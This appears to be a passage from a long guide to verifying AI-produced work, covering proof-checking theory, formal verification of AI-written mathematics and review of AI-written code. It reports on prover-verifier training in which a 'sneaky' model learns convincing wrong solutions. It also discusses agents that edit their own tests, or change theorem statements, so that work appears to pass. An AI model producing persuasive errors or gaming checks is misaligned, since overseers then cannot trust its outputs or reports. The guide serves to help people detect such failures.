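The encodings differ in four of the eight places. For a message of any length, changing one bit changes half of the encoding, because half of all groups include that bit.

A dishonest producer might submit a table that doesn't encode any message. To test for this, the checker picks two groups at random and adds their entries, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The sum has to match the entry for the group of positions that are in exactly one of the two. If a share δ of the entries would have to change to make the table valid, the table fails this test with probability at least δ/2.

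The checker also has to test whether the encoded message is a valid proof. The rules of the formal language become equations that the message's bits must satisfy, and the checker adds up a random selection of them. If even one equation is false, the sum is false half the time, for the same reason that Freivalds' test works. The checker can evaluate the sum by reading only a few entries from this table and a similar one for products of bits.

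This encoding is too long to use, because a message of n bits needs 2<sup>n</sup> entries. The full theorem uses more compact encodings based on polynomials. Arora and Safra cite later work that reduced the length to n<sup>1+ε</sup>, where ε is any small positive number, so the encoded proof need not be enormously longer than the original.

*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) proves the theorem by treating a claim as a list of constraints. When the claim is false, the best attempt at a proof may violate only one of the n constraints. Dinur transforms the list repeatedly until every attempt to prove a false claim violates at least a fixed share of the constraints, however long the list is.

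Without an encoding of this kind, a small random sample will usually miss a single bad line. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes the same problem in a method for letting customers audit the computation behind a language model's answer. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, then proves that a few randomly chosen parts of the computation are correct. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the system proved three of 161 parts at random, plus the first and last. A single bad part among the 161 had a 1.9% chance of being chosen. Strengthening the proof for each part doesn't raise that chance.

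### Why prose can't simply be encoded

The PCP theorem requires a fully formal statement and a formal proof, because the encoding depends on exact rules for what follows from what, and prose has no such rules. A program could put a research report through an error-correcting code, but that would only help detect letters that changed in transmission. The program would encode a bad inference along with everything else. Copying each line many times wouldn't help either, since the producer could leave the bad line out of most copies.

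Anyone who already has a formal proof can usually run a proof checker on all of it, so reading fewer bits saves little. Arora and Safra suspected that this application of their result was largely of theoretical interest. Related methods are more useful when a customer can't or doesn't want to repeat a huge computation. In Lim and Yong's test on a 70-billion-parameter model, producing a partial proof took 1,259 seconds, and checking it without access to the model's weights took 46 seconds.

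*Interactive proofs* replace the fixed text with questions. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced them for cryptography, and Babai independently introduced them as an extension of ordinary proofs, as Arora and Safra explain. The checker asks a prover random questions. A prover can always convince the checker of a true claim, but has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Suppose an AI system claims that two networks are different however their points are labelled. The checker secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels and asks which it was. A capable prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, with less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Like the PCP theorem, this works only for formally defined claims. Questioning a model about its market forecast may be useful, but a false forecast won't necessarily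 lead to a wrong answer.

### Cheaper measures for informal work

Reports and ordinary written proofs can still come with material that shortens the check:

- **Explicit dependencies.** Each lemma or claim lists the assumptions, earlier results and data it uses, so the checker doesn't have to work them out from the prose.
- **Links from claims to sources.** Each factual claim gives the page or table that supports it and quotes the relevant words. For a cited theorem, the author also explains why its conditions hold.
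- **Rerunnable scripts.** One command regenerates every calculated figure from the original data, using recorded software versions. The author includes a small test case that finishes in minutes.

Exact references and explanations might cut the time to check each cited result from 40 minutes to 15, which would save more than six of the 62 hours estimated for checking a proof.

These aids can mislead the checker. The producer chooses which words to quote, and the next paragraph of the source may contradict them, so the checker should read the surrounding text for a random sample of the links. A dependency list can leave out an unstated assumption. Rerunning a script shows that the code produces the reported figure, but the code may use the wrong method.

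Explicit structure can also help AI checkers. They found more of the known errors in research proofs when Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite the proofs as modules.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested whether training can make solutions easier for people to check. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. It became more accurate, but its solutions became longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

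Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, called the *prover*, together with a much smaller model, the *verifier*, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover, in a "helpful" role, earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In a "sneaky" role, the prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
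4. The next verifier trains on a mixture that includes these new solutions.

The sneaky role matters because a model rewarded only for convincing the verifier could learn to be persuasive instead of correct. Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. In a pilot study with some design flaws, contractors became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so this training can also produce errors that are harder for people to spot.

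Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of that power, and the solutions were hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings may explain some of these failures.

Models trained to write solutions that are easier to check were correct less often, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy in that earlier work at about 60% with the checkable style and 80% with training for correctness alone. The less accurate model may still be the better choice for a user who can only accept solutions that someone has checked.

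Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the "translator", rewrites the solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. On school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' prover was right only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that part of this model's shortfall may come from having no room to reason before writing its solution. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

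The translator's accuracy score also covers only the final answer. In a long proof, a translator could keep the conclusion but hide a gap in the argument or add a new mistake. Someone who has a model rewrite a proof should therefore check the whole rewrite, even if an expert has already checked the original.

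## Checking a long mathematical proof

Someone who has to accept or reject a long proof can do the work in this order:

1. Confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, and that it is new.
2. Find the lemmas that the rest of the argument depends on, and check those first.
3. Decide whether experts should read the proof or a model should formalise it.
4. If there is a formal proof, audit its statement.
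5. Record what nobody read.

The first two steps usually take hours instead of weeks, and either can make the rest unnecessary.

### Confirming the statement and its novelty

The checker should write out the theorem with all its assumptions and compare it with the question they wanted answered. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem, which asks whether solutions always stay smooth, has several versions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the result establishes versions C and D, in which an outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that most people mean the versions without such a force. A checker who needs the unforced result can stop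 without checking the rest of the proof.

Trying the theorem on simple and extreme cases can reveal a missing assumption. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from this leading journal, and AI audits found that seven had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false. Most of these assumptions were trivial, and an expert would have filled them in without noticing.

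A formal proof doesn't show that a theorem is new, because a proof checker accepts known theorems too. Someone has to search the literature and work out which ideas are new. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, did this for 38 groups of AI-written manuscripts, separating new lemmas and constructions from established tools and new combinations of those tools. Xie calls the judgements provisional, and some are mixed. A reviewer who isn't a specialist should therefore report "found no earlier proof" instead of "new".

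### Finding the lemmas that matter most

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. They came from a release of 722, all written by an internal model. OpenAI posted the release on 6 October 2026 and withdrew the three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Two of the three papers borrowed the faulty construction, so a reader could have checked either paper's own argument and still missed the problem. Listing the borrowed results first would have led the reader to the construction.

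The checker can draw a dependency graph, count how many later results depend on each lemma, and start with the lemmas that have the most. Among these, new lemmas and long calculations deserve more attention than standard facts. An AI system can prepare the graph. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a workflow for economics and computing papers in which an AI agent generates the graph from the paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems before formalising anything. The checker should still look for dependencies that the author didn't state.

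Suppose a 200-step proof has a 50% chance of containing one fatal error. Fifty of the steps prove new lemmas, and the other 150 are routine. The checker thinks an error is three times as likely in each new-lemma step as in each routine step, so any error is equally likely to be in either group. At 12 minutes a step, the new lemmas take ten hours to read. If the checker recognises every error and finds none there, the chance that the proof is flawed falls from 50% to 33%. Finding no error in ten hours of checking randomly chosen steps would have lowered it to only 43%. Accepting the proof would still require checking the 150 routine steps.

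### Reading or formalising

Expert reading works best on a small number of proofs in fields the readers know well. In February 2026, leading specialists set ten research problems for the First Proof challenge, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all of them. Six days after sharing the attempts, OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, based on expert feedback, it thought at least five had a high chance of being correct. Several others were still under review. OpenAI had at first believed that the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

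Even with only ten proofs to check and problem-setters who knew the solutions, a wrong proof passed its first readers. A complete set of verdicts would still be weak evidence of the model's general ability. If five of the ten proofs are correct, its success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. For some problems, OpenAI staff had also picked the best of several attempts.

Formalising a proof removes the need to read its steps, and it has recently become much faster. According to OpenAI's own account of the Navier–Stokes work, quoted by Willison, the agents reached their proof about 88 hours after launch. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in the proof checker Lean, a checking ratio of about 0.19 in elapsed time. This ratio excludes the human work of reviewing the 166-page report and checking that the Lean statement matches its claim, which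 independent mathematicians had not finished when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later in September.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives other examples. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. That month, a formal proof also confirmed the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which states that every odd number above five is the sum of three primes. The mathematician Harald Helfgott had claimed a proof in 2013, but it had problems, and the corrected argument ran to more than 500 pages.

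Ordinary papers cost much less to formalise. Garg estimates that one uses about a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription, or roughly $50. The 62-hour expert check in the earlier example would cost $6,200 at $100 an hour. The subscription price may not reflect the full computing cost, and people still have to audit the statement, but the gap is large enough that it usually makes sense to try formalisation first.

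Formalisation doesn't always work. Four of the 24 papers in Garg's collection are only partly formalised, because Lean's libraries lack some of the mathematics they need. Two of the four depend on results about computational complexity. By 2 October 2026, the best system had produced accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. If only part of a proof can be formalised, it makes sense to formalise the long calculations and have an expert read the rest.

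Readers can check some results quickly without Lean. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) supplies Lean proofs for nine conjectures that a model settled, but also works through several of the counterexamples in full so that readers can check them by hand.

### Auditing the formal statement

A formal proof can be valid but prove the wrong theorem if the formal statement differs from what its author meant. This difference is the *specification gap*.

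In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, including work on sphere packing, group theory and a lattice problem related to cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the solutions using tokens worth about $2,000 in total. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean.

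Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the published files and found 20.6 MB of machine-checked proofs and 55.6 KB of statements that people need to audit, or 379 bytes of proof for every byte of statement. By volume, formalisation has removed more than 99.7% of what people need to read.

The remaining reading is harder than its length suggests because the statement files contain 218 definitions written for this project. The auditor has to confirm that each one matches the standard meaning, whereas definitions from Mathlib, Lean's large community library, have already had many readers. The number of project-specific definitions ranges from three in the statement on multicolour Ramsey numbers to 60 in the one on spherical codes. Anyone commissioning a formal proof can ask for library definitions wherever they exist. This may make the files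 longer, but it gives the auditor less to check.

OpenAI's project file describes the development as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human specialist checked the statements, though they acknowledge that someone may have done so without recording it.

One of the ten results is in dispute. Connes's rigidity conjecture states that certain groups are uniquely determined by their von Neumann algebras, algebraic objects built from the groups. OpenAI's model produced a counterexample. According to a critique that appeared within a day, the groups in the counterexample fail one of the conjecture's conditions, that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the critique, which appeared to be machine-generated, and other commentators found an apparent error in it. Four weeks later, the dispute was unresolved.

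Kallel and El Louadi argue that reading the formal statement can't resolve the doubt, which concerns how the groups are constructed. But they report that the statement includes the disputed condition in its standard form. Lean accepted a proof that suitable groups exist, so a mistake about that condition should have made the formal proof fail. If the other definitions are also right, the formal result holds even if the written argument contains an error. A specialist could therefore start with the statement file, which has 223 lines and 22 local definitions. Reading it might take an afternoon, but Kallel and El Louadi expect a proper audit to take days, and few people know both Lean and this area of mathematics.

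The table adapts their list of possible mismatches. Two of the examples come from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres.

| What to check | Example |
|---|---|
| Order of "for every" and "there is" | A bound related to Flyspeck allowed a different constant for each packing, but the intended claim needed one constant for all packings |
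| A substitute for the original claim | Flyspeck proved a statement about density in a finite container, and an informal argument connects it to the usual definition |
| Local definitions | The August statements define 218 terms of their own |
| Range of objects covered | The Connes statement defines one property using only spaces from the same "universe", or level of Lean's hierarchy, as the group |
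| Models of computation | The August result on lattices has its own definitions of Turing machines and of the complexity class NP |

These are places to look for an error, and each may be harmless.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no program can certify that a formal statement matches an informal question. They adapt the argument from one that the philosopher James Fetzer made about computer programs in 1988. A program can only compare the statement with another formal version of the question, and someone then has to judge whether that version is right.

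Even if a person has to make the final judgement, AI systems can find many of the errors first. For the *Annals* dataset, people wrote and reviewed all 50 formal statements before running three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. The audits found mistakes in 11 statements, so human review alone had left at least 22% wrong. Nobody has reported another mistake since the corrected dataset came out. Such mistakes are also common in FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements that had received 511 such corrections by October 2026.

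AI auditors also raise false alarms. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined ten pairs of formal statements in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other. In nine of the pairs, Lean proved the two statements equivalent. The statements in one pair were identical word for word, yet GPT-5.2 scored one 10 and the other 2. A person should therefore check each objection before asking for a change.

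Programs can do the more mechanical parts of the audit. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, rebuilds the proof separately and lists its axioms, any unfinished steps and the assumptions it actually uses. The list of assumptions is useful because a theorem can retain an assumption after the step that needed it is removed. An auditor should also search for the few Lean commands that can bypass normal checking, such as `native_decide` and `implemented_by`.

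The auditor also has to make sure the model doesn't change the theorem statement while writing the proof. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using independent tools to compare the finished proofs with them. Experts can then approve the statements in that folder.

The best auditor is often someone who worked on the original theorem. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a result in quantum complexity theory. An author of the original paper joined the team to check the main statement and trace every definition it used down to Lean's basic terms.

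### When nobody reads the proof

A formal proof of a theorem doesn't verify everything in the written paper that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the Lean version of one estimate, in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper, is weaker than the written one. The weaker estimate may still be enough to prove the main theorem, and Lean checks whether it is. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate elsewhere can't rely on the Lean proof and has to check the written argument.

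In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it, and that long mechanical verifications of computer programs never go through this process because they are unreadable. Kallel and El Louadi think this objection still applies to AI-written formal proofs. They add that someone who reads a proof line by line also notices when its statement makes no sense, and that formalisation removes this incidental check.

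The usual reply is that correctness and understanding are separate aims. An engineer who needs a bound to hold can use a theorem without knowing why it is true, as people already do with most of the mathematics they rely on. But a mathematician who wants to extend the result needs the idea behind it, which is hard to learn from a formal proof of a million lines.

While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine. Readers had missed these errors, so mathematicians' checking of each other's work is unreliable for details. But all 96 errors were minor and correctable, so this checking had worked well for the theorem as a whole.

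People can also check a proof quickly when the argument is short enough. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians posted a shorter, human-checked version the same day and traced its main ideas to earlier work. An important theorem justifies paying for both a formal proof and an explanation of this kind, budgeted separately because neither can replace the other.

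### Recording what nobody read

The verdict on a long proof should come with a list of what each kind of check covered. Here is an example for an invented proof:

| Part | Check |
|---|---|
| Version | Manuscript and Lean files dated 1 June |
| Main statement | One specialist compared it and its nine local definitions with the paper |
| Lemmas 1 to 6 | Lean accepted the proofs, using only standard axioms |
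| Lemma 7 | One specialist read every step |
| Section 5, 12 pages | Two AI reviews found nothing, and nobody read it |
| Cited results | A specialist looked up five of the 15 |
| Novelty | A two-hour search found no earlier proof |

If the main theorem depends on Section 5, this proof has not been fully checked. The next checker can see from the record where to start, and anyone who later finds an error can see which verdicts it affects. The version matters because correcting one lemma can invalidate an earlier check of another.

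*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gives this kind of information about its review of the August results. It names the exact versions of the manuscript and code, and explains that an audit can examine the evidence for a proof without reconstructing every line. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* gives more detail in its Lean files, each of which starts with a note separating the theorems proved outright from those that rest on further assumptions.

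Kallel and El Louadi suggest summarising such records as one of four levels:

1. A proof checker has accepted the proof.
2. The statements are also in separate files, ready for an audit.
3. A named specialist has audited the statements.
4. A specialist has also published an argument that they match the original question.

They place the August results at the second level. The levels are convenient for comparing formal proofs, but they don't cover novelty or parts written only in prose.

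### Estimating the error rate of a large release

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, too many for anyone to read in full. According to Quanta Magazine, about a third of the results have formal proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a note from OpenAI warning that some of the others "could have issues".

The three withdrawals on the first day were 0.4% of the manuscripts. At least this share were seriously wrong, since the figure counts only errors that someone had found and that OpenAI considered bad enough for a withdrawal. Nobody could have read more than a small part of the release in a day, so a low number of withdrawals can mean either that the manuscripts are good or that few people have checked them.

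A count of withdrawals also leaves out errors that authors can repair. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes that OSVerify found in 11 of the company's preprints. The main conclusions survived revision, so this count would put the error rate for these preprints at zero.

The number of problems attempted is another reason for caution. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Suppose the model wrote a flawed proof for every problem it failed to solve, and internal review passed 1% of those proofs. Then about 37 of the 372 published solutions, or 10%, would be flawed. The real figure could be much lower, since the model may have given up on many problems and Lean would have caught errors in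 the formalised proofs.

A random audit would give an actual estimate. If the one-third share applies to manuscripts as well as results, about 480 of the manuscripts would have no formal proofs. An auditor could draw 59 of these at random and have specialists check each in full. At 62 hours each, as in the earlier example, the checks would take 3,658 expert hours and cost about $366,000 at $100 an hour. Reading all 722 manuscripts at the same rate would cost about $4.5 million.

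If the specialists found all 59 sound, the auditor could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the unformalised manuscripts, or 24 of them, were flawed. If the specialists recognised only 60% of flawed manuscripts, that bound would rise to about 8%. If they instead found six flawed manuscripts among the 59, the best estimate of the flawed share would be 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 21%.

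For the manuscripts with formal proofs, auditors would only have to check the formal statements. If each manuscript took a specialist eight hours, a sample of 59 would take 472 hours and cost about $47,000. This would give the same bound on the share with a wrong formal statement for about an eighth of the cost, but it wouldn't measure errors in the written arguments.

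## Checking a large software change

A checker can run a software change but not a written proof, so many errors in the change take little effort to find. It makes sense to run the automatic checks first, send the change back as soon as one finds a fatal error, and have experts read only the changes that pass.

The table lists the usual checks, roughly from least to most effort. The examples come from a made-up change that adds discount codes to an online shop.

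| Check | An error it can reveal | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Build and type check | The code calls a function that doesn't exist | A 20% discount entered as 2% |
| Existing tests | Customers without a code can no longer pay | A fault in the discounts, which are newer than the tests |
| New tests | The shop accepts an expired code | A case that the test writer overlooked or misunderstood |
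| Fuzzing (running the code on many generated inputs) | An unusual character in a code crashes the checkout | A wrong but plausible price |
| AI review | One of three payment pages ignores the expiry date | A clash with a rule that only the team knows |
| Human review | The shop needed a different kind of discount | A small slip 3,000 lines into the change |
| Formal proof | Any input for which the price breaks a stated rule | A rule that nobody stated |

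The order is approximate. An AI review can take less effort than writing good tests. Formal proof used to take by far the most effort of any check, but it is becoming easier.

### Checks that run the code

The build and the type check usually take minutes. They cover every line, including lines that no test runs, but they don't check whether the program does what it is meant to do.

Existing tests show whether the change has broken any behaviour they cover, provided the test run is sound. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment on automatic bug fixing in which the program under repair helped determine its own test results. An AI agent that can edit the tests creates a similar risk. The reviewer can rerun the tests as they were before the change, confirm that they all ran, and read any test the agent edited.

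For a bug fix, a new test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. That result shows only that the test can distinguish those two versions. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also requires the tests to reject every incorrect fix in a collection and accept every correct one. A team can approximate this by planting a few errors in the new code and counting how many the tests catch.

Fuzzing can try far more inputs than a person could write tests for. It finds crashes easily, but to find wrong results it needs a rule to check, such as "no price is below zero", or another version of the program to compare with. It can still miss rare bugs.

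*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi et al.) gives the example of a bug that affects one input in 10,000. The bug gets past 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, about 30,000 random inputs give a 95% chance of catching it, and running that many is often practical. But some bugs appear only on inputs that the generator never produces. Java's standard binary search had a bug that appeared only on very large lists, and it went unnoticed for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough list.

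### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Suppose the team asks for a change to the online shop so that "each discount code works once", meaning once per customer. The model interprets this as once in total and makes the shop cancel each discount code after its first use. It then writes a test in which a second customer tries the same code and the shop refuses it. The test fails on the old program, passes on the new one and runs every changed line, but the feature is wrong because the second customer should get the discount.

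Wu and colleagues warn that a new test can cover more behaviour and still be based on the same misreading that produced the faulty code. Hiding the test from the model while it writes the code doesn't prevent this, because the misreading comes from the request.

It is safer for someone who knows the purpose of the change to write down expected results before seeing the code, such as "customer B uses the code after customer A, and the shop accepts it". Writing twenty such lines takes much less time than reading thousands of lines of code. A different model given only the request could also write the tests, although different models often make the same mistakes.

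### What passing the tests leaves behind

Several groups have re-examined AI-written patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from open-source projects.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests, partly by generating plausible but wrong patches and adding tests that caught them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously accepted patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, since Wu and colleagues note that added tests can reject valid alternatives.

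*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) checked patches by Claude Opus 4.8 against formal specifications of the intended behaviour. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test still gave a wrong result for some input.

METR (2026) found that the projects' maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, using human-written changes as a baseline. The reasons for rejection, as summarised by daily.dev, included poor code quality as well as broken functions, so fewer than half of the patches had functional errors. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would.

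These percentages are residual error rates, because they describe patches that the tests had accepted. The false acceptance rate, the share of flawed patches that pass, is roughly half for tests like these. In *SWE-ABS*, 394 of the leading agent's 500 patches passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 83 of those. If those 83 and the 106 patches that failed the original tests were all flawed, the original tests accepted 83 of 189 flawed patches, or 44%. The same calculation gives nearly 60% for Claude Opus 4.8, which passed the tests on 85% of the problems.

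### Tests that reject good changes

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that tests in open-source projects often check one particular change, so they may require details that aren't in the problem description. A correct fix could fail because its error message is worded differently.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for benchmark tasks with this fault and relaxed only the excessive requirement. At least about half of 2,186 rejected patches then passed. Some of these may still be incorrect, but each had been rejected because of a single questionable requirement.

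AI-written tests can be much stricter. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined 30 tasks whose AI-written tests had needed revision. Before revision, the tests rejected 68% of one model's correct patches and 81% of another's, mostly because they required details of the original developer's solution. Revision lowered these rates to 34% and 49% but raised the false acceptance rates by 16 and 18 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra judged which patches were correct, so its errors affect all these figures.

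Using new tests as a filter can discard many correct changes. In *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), filtering patches this way raised the share that were correct but kept only 48% to 73% of the correct patches. When a change fails a new test, someone should check whether the request calls for the behaviour being tested.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a cautious method for adding tests. The method kept a new test only if it failed on a patch known to be wrong and passed on the reference solution and on every other accepted patch not known to be wrong. The kept tests caught 264 of 484 wrong patches. Most tasks that got no new test had no other accepted patch that could confirm one.

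### The load on human reviewers

If human reviewers examined the 394 patches that passed the original tests, caught half of the 83 flawed ones and approved the rest, about 12% of the approved patches would still be flawed. Whether reviewers can catch even half depends on how much time they have, and AI has greatly increased the amount of code they receive.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that significant lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer submits about 3.1 times as much code. AI agents account for over 80% of the increase in the number of changes. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

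Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured the effect across many companies. Companies adopted AI coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare each company's change after adoption with the trend at companies that had not yet adopted them. Their November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main results:

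| Measure | Change after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Review comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

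The estimate for completed tasks is unsettled, since the August version found no significant increase and ruled out an increase above 12%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that large gains in coding shrank by the time software reached users, which it attributes to the human steps in between.

Reviewers at these firms seem to have handled the extra code by working longer and asking for more corrections, and reported bugs did not increase. Woodruff had expected most teams to start approving changes without reading them, but withdrew that claim after seeing the data. However, these companies pay for software to analyse their engineering work, so they may be unusually careful, and a count of bug reports can miss serious outages.

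Developers' own accounts are less reassuring. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed survey answers from 2,590 others. In the survey, 47% said changes were too large at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. Among those who could compare with the period before AI coding, 47% said these shallow reviews had become more common and 19% said less common. Developers were also more often unable to explain their own changes. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people normally viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after accepting the fix.

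At the company, 82% of survey respondents had used AI review, and most respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet none of the four measures of AI review use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty, probably because those with the heaviest loads had the most reason to try it. These correlations can't show what would have happened without AI review, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. Still, adding an AI reviewer may not clear a team's backlog.

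Many organisations also let an agent review its own code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 47% said their organisation did this. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review.

AI may not cause every decline in review quality. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in comparison projects without agents.

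### Letting low-risk changes through

Meta has responded by removing human review from some changes. Its system, RADAR, applies several checks in sequence:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial reporting law.
2. A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. For changes written by people, only the 5% with the lowest risk normally qualify.
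3. An AI reviewer has to place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. Automatic builds and tests have to be in an acceptable state.

A person reviews changes that fail a check. Automated sources of changes must meet extra conditions. For example, a set of standing instructions for Meta's coding agent qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days.

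RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers later reversed the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth of that for other changes. RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so these figures are weak evidence of what human review would have added. Sending a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers would show how many errors the automatic checks miss.

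The remaining changes need more careful reading. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that large changes make reviewers worse at finding defects, so a reviewer facing 5,000 lines can reasonably ask the author to split them by behaviour. The author should also be able to explain each part.

### Proving that code meets a specification

A formal proof covers every input that the specification allows, so it avoids the sampling problem of tests and fuzzing. SWE-PROOF applies this to the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One of them concerns a plotting program that cut off part of a histogram because it had calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The formal version has four main parts:

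- The **specification** states that the box around the plot must contain every point and that each side must touch at least one.
- The **axioms** state what the new code assumes about existing functions that it calls but doesn't change.
- The **implementation** is the fix, written in a language that the verification software can handle, with a proof that it meets the specification.
- The **patch** makes the same change in the real Python program.

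The specification needs both halves. If it required only that the box contain every point, code that always drew an enormous box would pass.

No proof connects the specification to the original request, the axioms to the existing functions, or the implementation to the Python patch. Ma and colleagues checked these connections with AI auditors and generated inputs. For example, they compared each reference implementation with the corrected program on at least 100,000 inputs. Because these checks could miss an error in any of the connections, the proof may not show that the patch does what was requested.

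Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of problems without a formal specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. The most common fault in these specifications was that they constrained only part of the required behaviour.

Ma and colleagues report that 56% of the model's specifications passed their audit. They also report failure rates of 92% for unsolved problems and 51% for solved ones. Those rates imply that fewer than half passed overall, so the two sets of figures can't cover the same specifications. In both sets, a large share of the specifications were inadequate.

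The 95.1% figure is optimistic for ordinary work because the system that wrote the correct specifications had access to the known solution and its tests, which nobody has for a new change. The problems were also small, with fixes averaging 14 lines across two functions. A 5,000-line change is more than 350 times as long and would probably need many more axioms about the surrounding code.

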